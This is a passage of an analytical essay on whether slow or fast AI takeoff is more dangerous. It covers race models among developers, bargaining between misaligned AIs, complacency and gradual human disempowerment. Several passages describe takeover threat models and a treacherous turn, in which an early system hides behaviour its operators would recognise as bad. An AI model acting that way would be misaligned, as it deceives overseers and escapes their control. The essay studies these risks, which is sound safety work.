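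If Kokotajlo is right, a slow takeoff may pass through a stage with many rivals and still have a unipolar outcome. That would reduce the danger of endless spread, but it would not remove the earlier danger that several developers compete for the lead and some cut back on safety to get it.

### The price of having one winner

Preventing rivals requires someone to have the power to prevent them. In the 2018 comment, the lone winner of a fast takeoff is an aligned AI, but how safe that is depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If Herd is right that the first systems will obey their owners, a single winner could let a company's leadership or a head of government rule everyone else without needing soldiers, workers or voters. Past rulers with no serious rivals have often treated their subjects badly, especially where they risked nothing by it. Those rulers still depended on human cooperation,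 and a ruler with sufficiently capable AI might not.

Neither a single winner nor a group of rivals is always safer. Suppose each actor independently has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse overwhelming power. With one winner, the chance of tyranny is 10%. If ten actors have powerful AI and the first to attack wins, the chance that at least one is willing to attack is about 65%. If attacks usually fail, the same ten can keep one another in check, and the risk may be well below 10%. The balance between attack and defense therefore matters more than the number of actors.

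People who already distrust concentrated power have another reason to resist a pivotal act. They would have to accept a definite loss now to avoid a larger disaster that may never come, and many predicted disasters never happened. People prevented some of them by acting on the warnings, but that is hard to prove afterwards. A developer who wanted to rule the world could also use the danger of proliferation as an excuse.

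### Bargaining and defense

Even misaligned AIs may prefer a deal to a war. Suppose two equally strong systems want the same resources, and a war would destroy a fifth of those resources. Each has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40% of the original total from fighting and 50% from splitting it peacefully. Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, has argued that AIs could reach such deals easily by merging their goals. They would jointly build or become a system that pursues a weighted combination of what each wants, so neither would have to trust the other afterwards.

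If this works, the aligned AI in the 2018 argument doesn't have to defeat its rivals, but only be strong enough to win a good share for people. But present methods don't give AIs a clear list of goals that could be merged. Each side would also have to check that the other was sincere, and reading a complex system's code or parameters might not reveal what it intends. A copy hidden elsewhere could break the agreement later. People would also be in a weak position if no aligned system bargained for them, since they are easier to threaten and kill than software with backup copies.

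In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is more optimistic about a world with many AIs. He thinks it more likely than not that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He broadly expects unaligned AIs to become part of society and pursue their goals by campaigning for legal rights. An AI that wanted to take over would face governments and companies that could use their own AIs to find weak points in software, watch for intrusions and help investigate suspicious activity. On this view, a slow takeoff is safer because defensive tools spread before any system is powerful enough to make them useless.

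Herd accepts that AGI might improve network security, but he thinks an attacker could avoid the network by building up in secret. A defense against that would have to find hidden factories, which again raises the issue of how much surveillance people would accept. The present world, with several nuclear powers, stays safe even though nuclear and biological weapons already favor the attacker. It has helped that few actors have nuclear weapons and that anyone who used them against another nuclear power could expect retaliation. AI could weaken both protections if it spread much more widely than nuclear weapons or let an attacker win without suffering a counterattack.

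Defenses might also work for years without protecting people in the long run. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a world in which competition among AIs ends badly for humans despite defensive technology, something like property rights, and a protected zone for Earth.

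## The argument from racing: close competitors cut safety

A developer with a rival close behind may test less, release earlier or put off safety research, because time spent on safety gives the rival a chance to take the lead. Unlike the argument from many rivals, which is about how many people end up with powerful AI, this argument is about what developers do while building it, so it applies even if there are only two developers and neither system ever leaks.

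In a takeoff of a few weeks, hardly anyone could join the race after it began. In a slow takeoff, the intermediate systems earn money and give armies an advantage for years, so more companies and governments have reason to enter. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, a commenter, Mauricio, expected a worse race to the bottom for this reason. The leader may also change often, since followers have time to copy, and a developer that has just lost the lead will want to regain it quickly.

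JP Addison, who started that discussion, also worried that a slow takeoff would give developers time to grow very large. He supposed that a safe system costs 10% more to build. He thought a few laboratories that aren't yet ruthless about costs might agree to pay that, but a trillion-dollar company would give up 10% of its budget only under a lot of public pressure.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this that later writers have often used. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

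A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

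*s* = Δ / *e*

If the leader chooses any more safety than this, the follower does better by overtaking it, so the leader chooses this level in equilibrium. When the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can choose total safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it.

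The race lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff in this model. For two teams with enmity of 1, the payoff is half the winner's average safety. If *µ* is also 1, the average lead is a third, so each team expects a payoff of one sixth. If both could commit to total safety, each would expect one half.

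### What makes the race more dangerous

The chance of disaster also depends on how much teams know. These figures follow from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
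| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, but adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

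A higher *µ* means that success depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions. Raising *µ* from 1 to 2 greatly lowers the risk, as does halving enmity. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested favoring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, and reducing enmity by building trust or merging projects.

In this model, teams take more risks when they know how capable they or their rivals are. A leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. Teams without this information choose one safety level for every situation, which is safer on average.

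### Where takeoff speed comes in

The model doesn't include takeoff speed. Each team chooses its safety level once, and then one team wins. Using the model to argue that slow takeoff is dangerous requires assuming that slow takeoffs have smaller leads. Under that assumption, slow takeoffs are less safe, because the leader's safety in the model is proportional to its lead. But Mauricio pointed out that a slow takeoff might give one developer the time and economies of scale to build a large lead well before AGI.

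A slow takeoff could also reduce enmity between competitors. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be very powerful and transformative, which fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one. In a slow takeoff, the company in second place may still have a good business, which would give it less reason to see a rival's success as a disaster.

Suppose that in a fast takeoff the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety is 0.4. In a slow takeoff the lead is only 0.1. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the slow takeoff is more dangerous. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the slow takeoff is safer. In this model, a slow takeoff is therefore more dangerous only if it shrinks the lead by a larger factor than it shrinks enmity.

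Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that if a race takes a while, each team keeps reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. A very short race might end before safety had fallen that far.

### Races with many rounds

In some later models, developers choose repeatedly whether to take safety precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), they must complete a number of rounds to win. In each round they either follow safety procedures, which costs money and slows them down, or skip them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses this game with a chance of disaster that rises each time the winner skips a precaution.

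Researchers have since had people play games like this. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one, taken from Domingos and Han. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5. Unsafe rounds also pay more immediately, but they raise the company's own risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader wins a prize of 100. Two companies that always play safe will tie and get 50 each, so one unsafe round could be worth another 50 to either of them, compared with an immediate gain of only 1.4.

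*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Their choices also depended on what the opponent had just done. If companies behave similarly, a slow takeoff in which the lead keeps changing would be dangerous, because more companies would spend time behind. But companies may behave differently, because they have employees and regulators and could lose the business, while the players were competing for a prize in an experiment.

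### When rivals hold back

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when competitors would stop or slow down without anyone forcing them to. They start from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

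In the model, two firms develop AI until each decides to stop for good. Development raises a firm's profits but also risks permanently ending both firms' profits. If another month would raise a firm's profits by 5% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. When each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, neither goes past that point in any equilibrium.

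The result changes if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then lose ground for a long time before its rival follows, so there are equilibria in which both continue until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

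*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading system is ahead of it. The firms race if that risk is low. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the risk is high enough, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

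In one example, safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed, so the intermediate range of risk runs from 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. If safety research moves nine tenths as fast, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint possible. Restraint is still fragile in the intermediate range. In another example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected payoff, but that loss is enough to make it race too.

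Firms may also be able to hide their progress until they release a system. If firms advance at half speed while doing safety research, and outsiders see each system six months late, a firm that secretly skips this research can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. For intermediate risks, restraint lasts only if the delay before outsiders see a system is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

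Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races worse, whereas Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps. The results differ largely because teams in the first model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose repeatedly, so a firm can also hold back for as long as it sees its rival doing the same.

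Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that firms know how large the danger is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. In these models, firms race when they believe the risk is low, so a firm that underestimates a high risk will race too.

### A race that sets the length of takeoff

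*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) is more directly about takeoff, which Gan defines as the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Reaching the end of takeoff earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them.

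Gan sets up his model so that a race among three developers takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a common rule holding all three to the pace that is best for them as a group would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

The gap comes from how much safety a month of delay has to buy before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.25 percentage points. In the race, the reduction has to be at least

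*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much an early arrival helps to win the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = ½, this comes to about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. The competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of them. Most of the rest arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that it creates.

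More competitors make this race faster. Two developers would take about 28 months, with a 53% risk, and four would take less than 15 months, with an 81% risk. If a slow takeoff draws in new entrants, they could therefore speed it up considerably. One developer can't do much about this alone. If one of the three almost stops its capability research, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%.

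Even requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect, because developers respond to the extra safety by putting more of their remaining computing power into capability research. If every developer raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the race falls from 75% to about 54%.

Gan's results depend heavily on assumed numbers, including the 75%. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but there is much less risk to remove. He also models a technology for which the race takes 36 months, and again finds that a common rule would make it much safer. That test can't show whether a slower race is safer than a faster one, because he sets the risk of the race at 75% in both cases.

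Gan's model helps separate two reasons a takeoff might be slow. If developers agree to slow down, the race is weaker by definition, and the takeoff is much safer in the model. The argument from racing is about takeoffs that are slow because the technology is difficult, where developers may still be going as fast as they can.

### Is a fast takeoff a fiercer race?

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten) that AI is a race with a winner only if takeoff is fast. Edison got rich from electricity and Ford from cars, but neither invention changed the balance of power for long, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber. A country two years behind has somewhat worse AI, and it can steal the technology and catch up.

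In a fast takeoff, a developer with a six-month lead could gain technology overnight that nobody else can match. A rival's victory would then be close to a disaster for everyone else, so enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model would be near 1. Alexander adds that rushing also makes least sense in this case, because nobody would have time to find and fix the AI's faults between one level of capability and the next. He doubts that such a takeoff will happen with present methods, because computing power is often the limit.

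His objection is about the size of the prize. In Gan's model, the risk in the race is 75% if the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. The risk falls to 49% if the prize makes up a quarter and rises to 81% if it makes up three quarters. A slow takeoff with a modest prize could therefore be safer than a fast one, even if the competitors are closer together.

But people can race hard for an advantage that doesn't exist. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could push otherwise responsible people to cut corners, and officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Racing would probably also make developers more secretive, making it harder to correct a mistaken belief about how far ahead a rival is.

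Alexander also thinks people exaggerate how much it matters who wins. He argues that if AI produced almost unlimited wealth and stayed aligned, most present leaders would have no reason to mistreat anyone. He therefore wouldn't give up much of humanity's chance of survival to get the right winner. Leaders who agreed would have low enmity even in a fast takeoff, but governments that already see each other as military threats would find it hard to agree.

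### Time for agreements and for customers

A slow takeoff gives competitors more chances to respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes how two firms can sustain restraint through a threat. Both hold AI development to the pace of safety research, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. The threat works only if racing would leave both worse off and the rival has time to respond. If cheating takes six months to discover, the rival would have time to respond in a ten-year takeoff but not in a three-month one.

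A slow takeoff gives competitors more time to cooperate even when the prize is large, although a larger prize makes cheating more tempting. But cooperation also requires some way of checking what competitors are doing. A ten-year takeoff in which companies hide their best systems could offer fewer chances to cooperate than a two-year takeoff with inspectors in every laboratory.

Mauricio argued against Addison that customers and regulators can also punish unsafe products, but only if products are on sale before the critical point. Companies want safe products and talented employees, many of whom care about safety. Small and medium accidents in a slow takeoff could also frighten people into changing what they buy and what the law allows. Mauricio thought that expecting this reaction would itself make companies pay some attention to safety. At worst, he argued, customers and regulators would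 ignore the danger, leaving developers with about the same incentives as in a sufficiently fast takeoff. Addison replied with his point about the 10% extra cost, though he wasn't sure whether alignment might also make a product more valuable to customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this kind of pressure. The company that provides a language model and the firms that use it each choose how much to invest in safety to maximize their own profits. Profit incentives should work best for faults that customers notice, such as an assistant that leaks their data. They are weaker against a treacherous turn, because buyers see nothing wrong until it is too late. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so if a disaster would cost the world a hundred times the company's value, profit alone gives it a reason to count at most 1% of the harm.

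These restraints may weaken as a slow takeoff nears its end. If progress speeds up, a lead of a few months becomes more valuable, as Kokotajlo argued. There is also less time left to detect and respond to cheating, and a developer that expects an agreement to collapse has a reason to break it first. The experimental race had a hidden number of rounds, so players couldn't plan for the last one. Real developers wouldn't know the end date either, but they could see it approaching as AI took over more of their research. A slow takeoff might therefore have a mild race for years and a fierce one in its final months, with more competitors than a fast takeoff would have.

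## The argument from complacency: people get used to gradual danger

If the race is fiercest only at the end of a slow takeoff, years of fairly calm progress will come first. Most of the case for a slow takeoff assumes that people will spend those years noticing and fixing problems. They may instead get used to each new level of AI, so that when a system becomes dangerous, few people are still looking for danger.

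### One big step or many small ones

Physicists have at least twice checked whether an experiment could destroy the world. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion could start a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere, and concluded that this was very unlikely. Scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce anything that threatened the Earth, and found that it couldn't. In both cases people were about to cross a clear line on a known date, so it was natural to do one careful review first.

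A fast takeoff might include a similar moment, just before someone switches on a much more powerful system. In a slow takeoff, each model is only slightly more capable than one that people already use without disaster, so no single step seems to need a special review.

Suppose a full review costs $10 million and catches 80% of dangerous faults, and a disaster would cost the developer $500 million. If the developer makes one leap with a 10% risk, the review prevents an expected loss of $40 million, so it is worth doing. If the developer splits the leap into ten steps with a 1% risk each, reviewing any one step prevents an expected loss of only $4 million. A developer that judges each step separately will skip every review and face a total risk of 9.6%, compared with 2% for the reviewed leap. It could avoid this by reviewing several steps together. Small changes may also be cheaper to review,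 and if each review costs $1 million, all ten are worth doing.

The two historical cases are weak evidence that a clear line makes people careful. Both reviews were reassuring, so nobody knows whether the projects would have stopped if the answer had been less certain. And if the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody would have survived to report it. People have also sometimes been careful without a clear line. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed to limit research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they knew more about its risks, although the worry was about a whole field rather than one experiment.

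Familiarity with AI could make people more cautious or less. A serious accident, or AI running something as important as an electricity grid, might lead people to treat it like nuclear power, which nearly everyone agrees needs extensive precautions. Or years of safe use might make anyone who still warns about it sound alarmist. People may also check AI less as it gets better. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers by hand, because the person is much more likely to make a mistake, so occasional small errors by the calculator could go unnoticed for a long time.

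By then, stopping would also be expensive, because companies that have reorganized their work around AI can't easily go back, even if they have lost no power to it. People have given up technologies before, but mostly when the harm was visible and continuing, or when they lost little by stopping.

A forum post that makes most of this argument still concludes that a slow takeoff is safer overall, because small steps make faults easier to catch and outsiders have more time to intervene. How much the extra time helps depends on how good the institutions are.

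### What eight safe steps should teach

Worrying less after a long run of safe experience can be reasonable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no step in AI development is catastrophic, and a 50% chance that exactly one of the next ten steps is, with each of the ten equally likely to be the catastrophic one.

This is like drawing one ticket from a box of twenty. Ten tickets are blank, and the other ten are numbered 1 to 10 for the step at which disaster strikes. Each safe step rules out one numbered ticket. After eight safe steps, twelve tickets are left, and two of them are numbered. The chance of disaster at any remaining step has fallen from 10 in 20 to 2 in 12, but the chance of disaster at the next step has risen from 1 in 20 to 1 in 12.

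| Safe steps so far | Chance that a dangerous step lies ahead | Chance that the next step is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 38% | 6% |
| 8 | 17% | 8% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

After eight safe steps, it is correct to be more optimistic about AI overall but a mistake to take less care over the ninth step, which is riskier than the first one was. The mistake is easy to make. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies the same mathematics in problems such as looking through a desk for a letter that may not be there. With each empty drawer, the searcher should be less confident of finding the letter at all but more confident of finding it in the next drawer. People have great trouble working this out.

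The example also shows why warnings lose credibility. Someone who warns before each of the first eight steps has a 60% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, even though each step carries a risk of at least 5%. That person will probably look foolish by the ninth step, when a warning is more justified than it was at any earlier step.

Dependence on AI can make even a perfect reasoner less willing to stop. Over the eight steps, the risk of the next step rises by two thirds. If the harm from stopping doubles meanwhile, the case for stopping is weaker at the end than it was at the start.

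How much a run of safe steps should reassure people depends on which steps are most likely to be dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous and that, if it is, each step carries a 10% risk, however many have already gone well. Eight safe steps then lower the risk of the next one from 5% to 3%, so people can reasonably relax a little. But later systems are more capable and could do more damage. Suppose instead that, if AI is dangerous, one of ten steps is the dangerous one, and that the likelihood rises evenly until the tenth step is ten times as likely as the first to be that one. The risk of the next step then goes from just under 1% at the start to 12% after eight safe steps.

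A safe track record is even less reassuring if an AI is heading for a treacherous turn, because a weak system's good behavior is then no evidence that it is aligned. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described an early system that understands its situation just well enough to avoid behavior its operators would recognize as bad, and he expected the operators to be pleased with it.

### Shifting baselines

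Environmental research offers some evidence of how people get used to gradual change. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it saw at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. By the time the next generation starts, stocks have fallen, and the lower level becomes the new standard. Pauly argued from his field, without an experiment, but others have since found the pattern among people who fish for a living. In the Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had once been common there, although older people still remembered it.

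People can also shift their baselines well within a lifetime. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared the number of posts about the weather in each county and week with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year. People posted more about the weather when cold weather was unusually cold, or when hot and humid weather was unusually hot. But the effect faded as the same conditions came back year after year. After about five years of unusual cold, people no longer found it worth mentioning. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and especially two to four years earlier.

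Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention it. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on the conditions without feeling any better about them. When the researchers applied the shifting baseline to projections of severe warming up to 2100, temperatures were only slightly above what people would expect, and in about a quarter of years the weather would seem cooler than normal.

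Moore and colleagues point out that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. Record-hot days may also be harder to get used to, since *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports that they have an outsized effect on how people perceive heat. But noticing the weather doesn't reliably change people's minds about its cause. The same article describes a review of 73 papers, many of which found no link between people's experience of weather and their beliefs about climate change, especially the papers with the best methods for showing cause and effect.

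The way a gradual change is presented also affects how serious people think it is. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants were told about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years, and others saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The trend was equally strong in both graphs. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 387 people who saw the lake graphs rated the effect of climate change at 7.5 on average, and the 379 who saw the temperature graphs rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures. A third experiment, with data from five real lakes, had similar results.

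Liu and colleagues think yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze, makes a steady change look sudden. In a second experiment, 73% of people shown lake graphs said they saw a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of people shown temperature graphs. The chance of freezing had actually fallen steadily. People who saw such a point also rated the effect of climate change higher. A statistical model built to detect sudden changes also wrongly detected one, so the illusion may come partly from the data. The participants looked at decades of data in one sitting, whereas people live through climate change year by year. Nobody measured whether the participants would do anything about it.

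People often illustrate such findings with a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water that is heated slowly, and dies. The story is false. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs stayed in slowly heated water only if he had removed their brains, while intact frogs tried to escape at 25 °C. In a few experiments in the 1870s, frogs reportedly stayed put when the water was heated more slowly, but modern biologists reject the story. In a 2018 test that used a slowly heated dry container, all the bullfrogs that were not severely dehydrated got out.

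### From weather to AI

AI is changing much faster than the climate. Suppose people judge AI against the systems they knew four years earlier. In four years the world warms by roughly a tenth of a degree, far less than the temperature changes from one day to the next. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR reported in 2025, it grows more than a hundredfold in four years. The comparison with weather therefore fits a takeoff of several decades better than one of three years. But people may get used to new products much faster than to new weather, and Moore and colleagues' data can't show how quickly people get used to products.

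A person can also notice that AI is improving and still miss that it is becoming more dangerous. Even after people stopped talking about extreme temperatures, the temperatures still made them unhappy. But a more capable AI may be both more dangerous and more pleasant to use, so users might not feel any discomfort. In this respect, complacency could be a bigger problem with AI than with the climate.

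Most of the people in these studies were members of the public. Developers and regulators can compare each new model with a fixed standard, as climate scientists do with temperatures, but experts with good measurements can get used to danger too. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the seals in its booster rockets. Several shuttles had landed safely with such damage, and managers came to accept it as tolerable. All seven people on board Challenger died when a seal failed. AI developers who keep releasing models with known faults and seeing no disaster are less like people tweeting about the weather than like those managers, whose position was fairly similar.

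Liu and colleagues' results suggest that giving people yes-or-no facts about AI, instead of slowly rising scores, could partly counter complacency. People may worry more when they hear that a model can take over a computer network without help than when they hear that its test score rose from 61% to 68%. The capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman have proposed would turn gradual progress into facts of this kind and give developers set points for careful review. But people could get used to thresholds too if models cross several without causing harm.

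### Covid and the size of the response

Many people who expect a slow takeoff think that AI's effects will become too large to ignore. Christiano wrote that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied by citing Covid. The pandemic developed fairly smoothly, in predictable waves, and everyone knew about it. Yet the US drug regulator, in his view, still worked at a leisurely pace, and once rich countries had most of the vaccines they needed, nobody hurried to build more factories for everyone else. He thought that people who worry about AI tend to imagine everyone else reacting to a crisis as they would, when in practice politicians weren't even discussing the measures these people would take immediately.

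Yudkowsky said this wasn't an argument about fast or slow takeoff as such. It is still relevant to comparing the two, because a slow takeoff is much less of an advantage if people see the danger and respond badly.

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* compares a slow takeoff to the Covid pandemic. A slow takeoff is supposed to let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Governments had those chances with Covid and mostly wasted them. They had been through SARS, a related disease, but didn't apply its lessons widely enough. Many countries didn't build up protective equipment and testing in February 2020. As late as March, some articles still described the disease as no worse than flu.

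A commenter objected that Covid came on so quickly that it was more like a fast takeoff. The writer replied that the response in 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months, and that the lack of preparation before 2020 was a better guide to a slow one. On that reading, governments failed in the way that matters for a slow takeoff because they had years of warning about coronaviruses and did too little before the pandemic.

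Covid shows that people can act on a large scale against a visible danger. Within weeks of the first large outbreaks, governments had closed schools and businesses across much of the world, and regulators authorized the first vaccines in less than a year. But the response was often late, and it left out some of the measures that would have helped most. A serious AI failure might likewise bring strong action that does little about the main risk. For example, governments might ban the product that failed while developers went on training more powerful systems.

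### Slow harms that people did stop

People have sometimes acted in time against a danger that built up gradually. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody could feel the layer thinning, but in 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used the gases. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Every country has since joined it, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

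Governments have also greatly reduced acid rain in Europe and North America and removed lead from gasoline, so people do sometimes respond to slow harms. But the ozone case was unusually favorable. A few companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. The discovery of a "hole" also gave people a sudden, vivid event in the middle of a gradual process, much as the lake graphs did. AI developers would be giving up something far more valuable, and they have no obvious substitute to sell.

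The treaty also came thirteen years after the first warning. If people responded that slowly to a ten-year takeoff, and started only when it began, it would be over before they reached an agreement. They would need to act on warnings from before the takeoff or respond as quickly as governments did after 1985.

Even a slow and clumsy response may be better than what a fast takeoff allows. In the scenario Yudkowsky considers most likely, the economy grows at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. People would have no time to become complacent about the final system or to do anything about it. If a takeoff lasts ten years and there is only a 10% chance each year that people take the danger seriously enough to act, the chance that they do so at least once is still about 65%, although they may act too late.

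A fast takeoff would get the careful review that the first atomic bomb got only if people knew beforehand which step was decisive. The physicists in 1945 knew when they would set off the bomb, but AI developers may not know that the next training run is different. In one fast takeoff that Yudkowsky sketches as an example, not a prediction, an AI produces a better version of itself and its excited developers give the new system ten times as much computing power. They debate whether to tell someone outside the company and decide not to.

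People could be just as complacent before a fast takeoff as during a slow one. They would also have had years of experience with AI too weak to do much harm, and nothing in those years would have prepared them for the sudden jump in capability. Complacency therefore makes a slow takeoff more dangerous only if people facing a fast one would recognize the decisive step in advance and be willing to stop before taking it.

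## The argument from gradual disempowerment: humans lose influence without a takeover

Even if people notice a danger in time, a slow takeoff may leave them less and less able to act on it, because much of their influence over companies and governments comes from those institutions needing them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. They think this could end in human extinction or something about as bad. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version as a position paper.

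### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. One reason is that people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Another, easier to overlook, is that companies, armies and governments have always needed people to do their work, and people who are treated badly enough work less, leave or rebel. If AI does the work, that pressure disappears, and votes and purchases probably have less influence too.

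*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay, questions the argument's starting point that civilization is still organized around human flourishing. If it isn't, people have less to lose to AI, but they also begin with weaker means of defending themselves.

Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people to do others. AI that does nearly everything better and more cheaply would leave people little other work, and a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. People would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. Companies might increasingly produce what other AI-run companies buy, such as chips and electricity. If those companies bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, a household on a fixed income would become much poorer even though nobody had taken anything from it.

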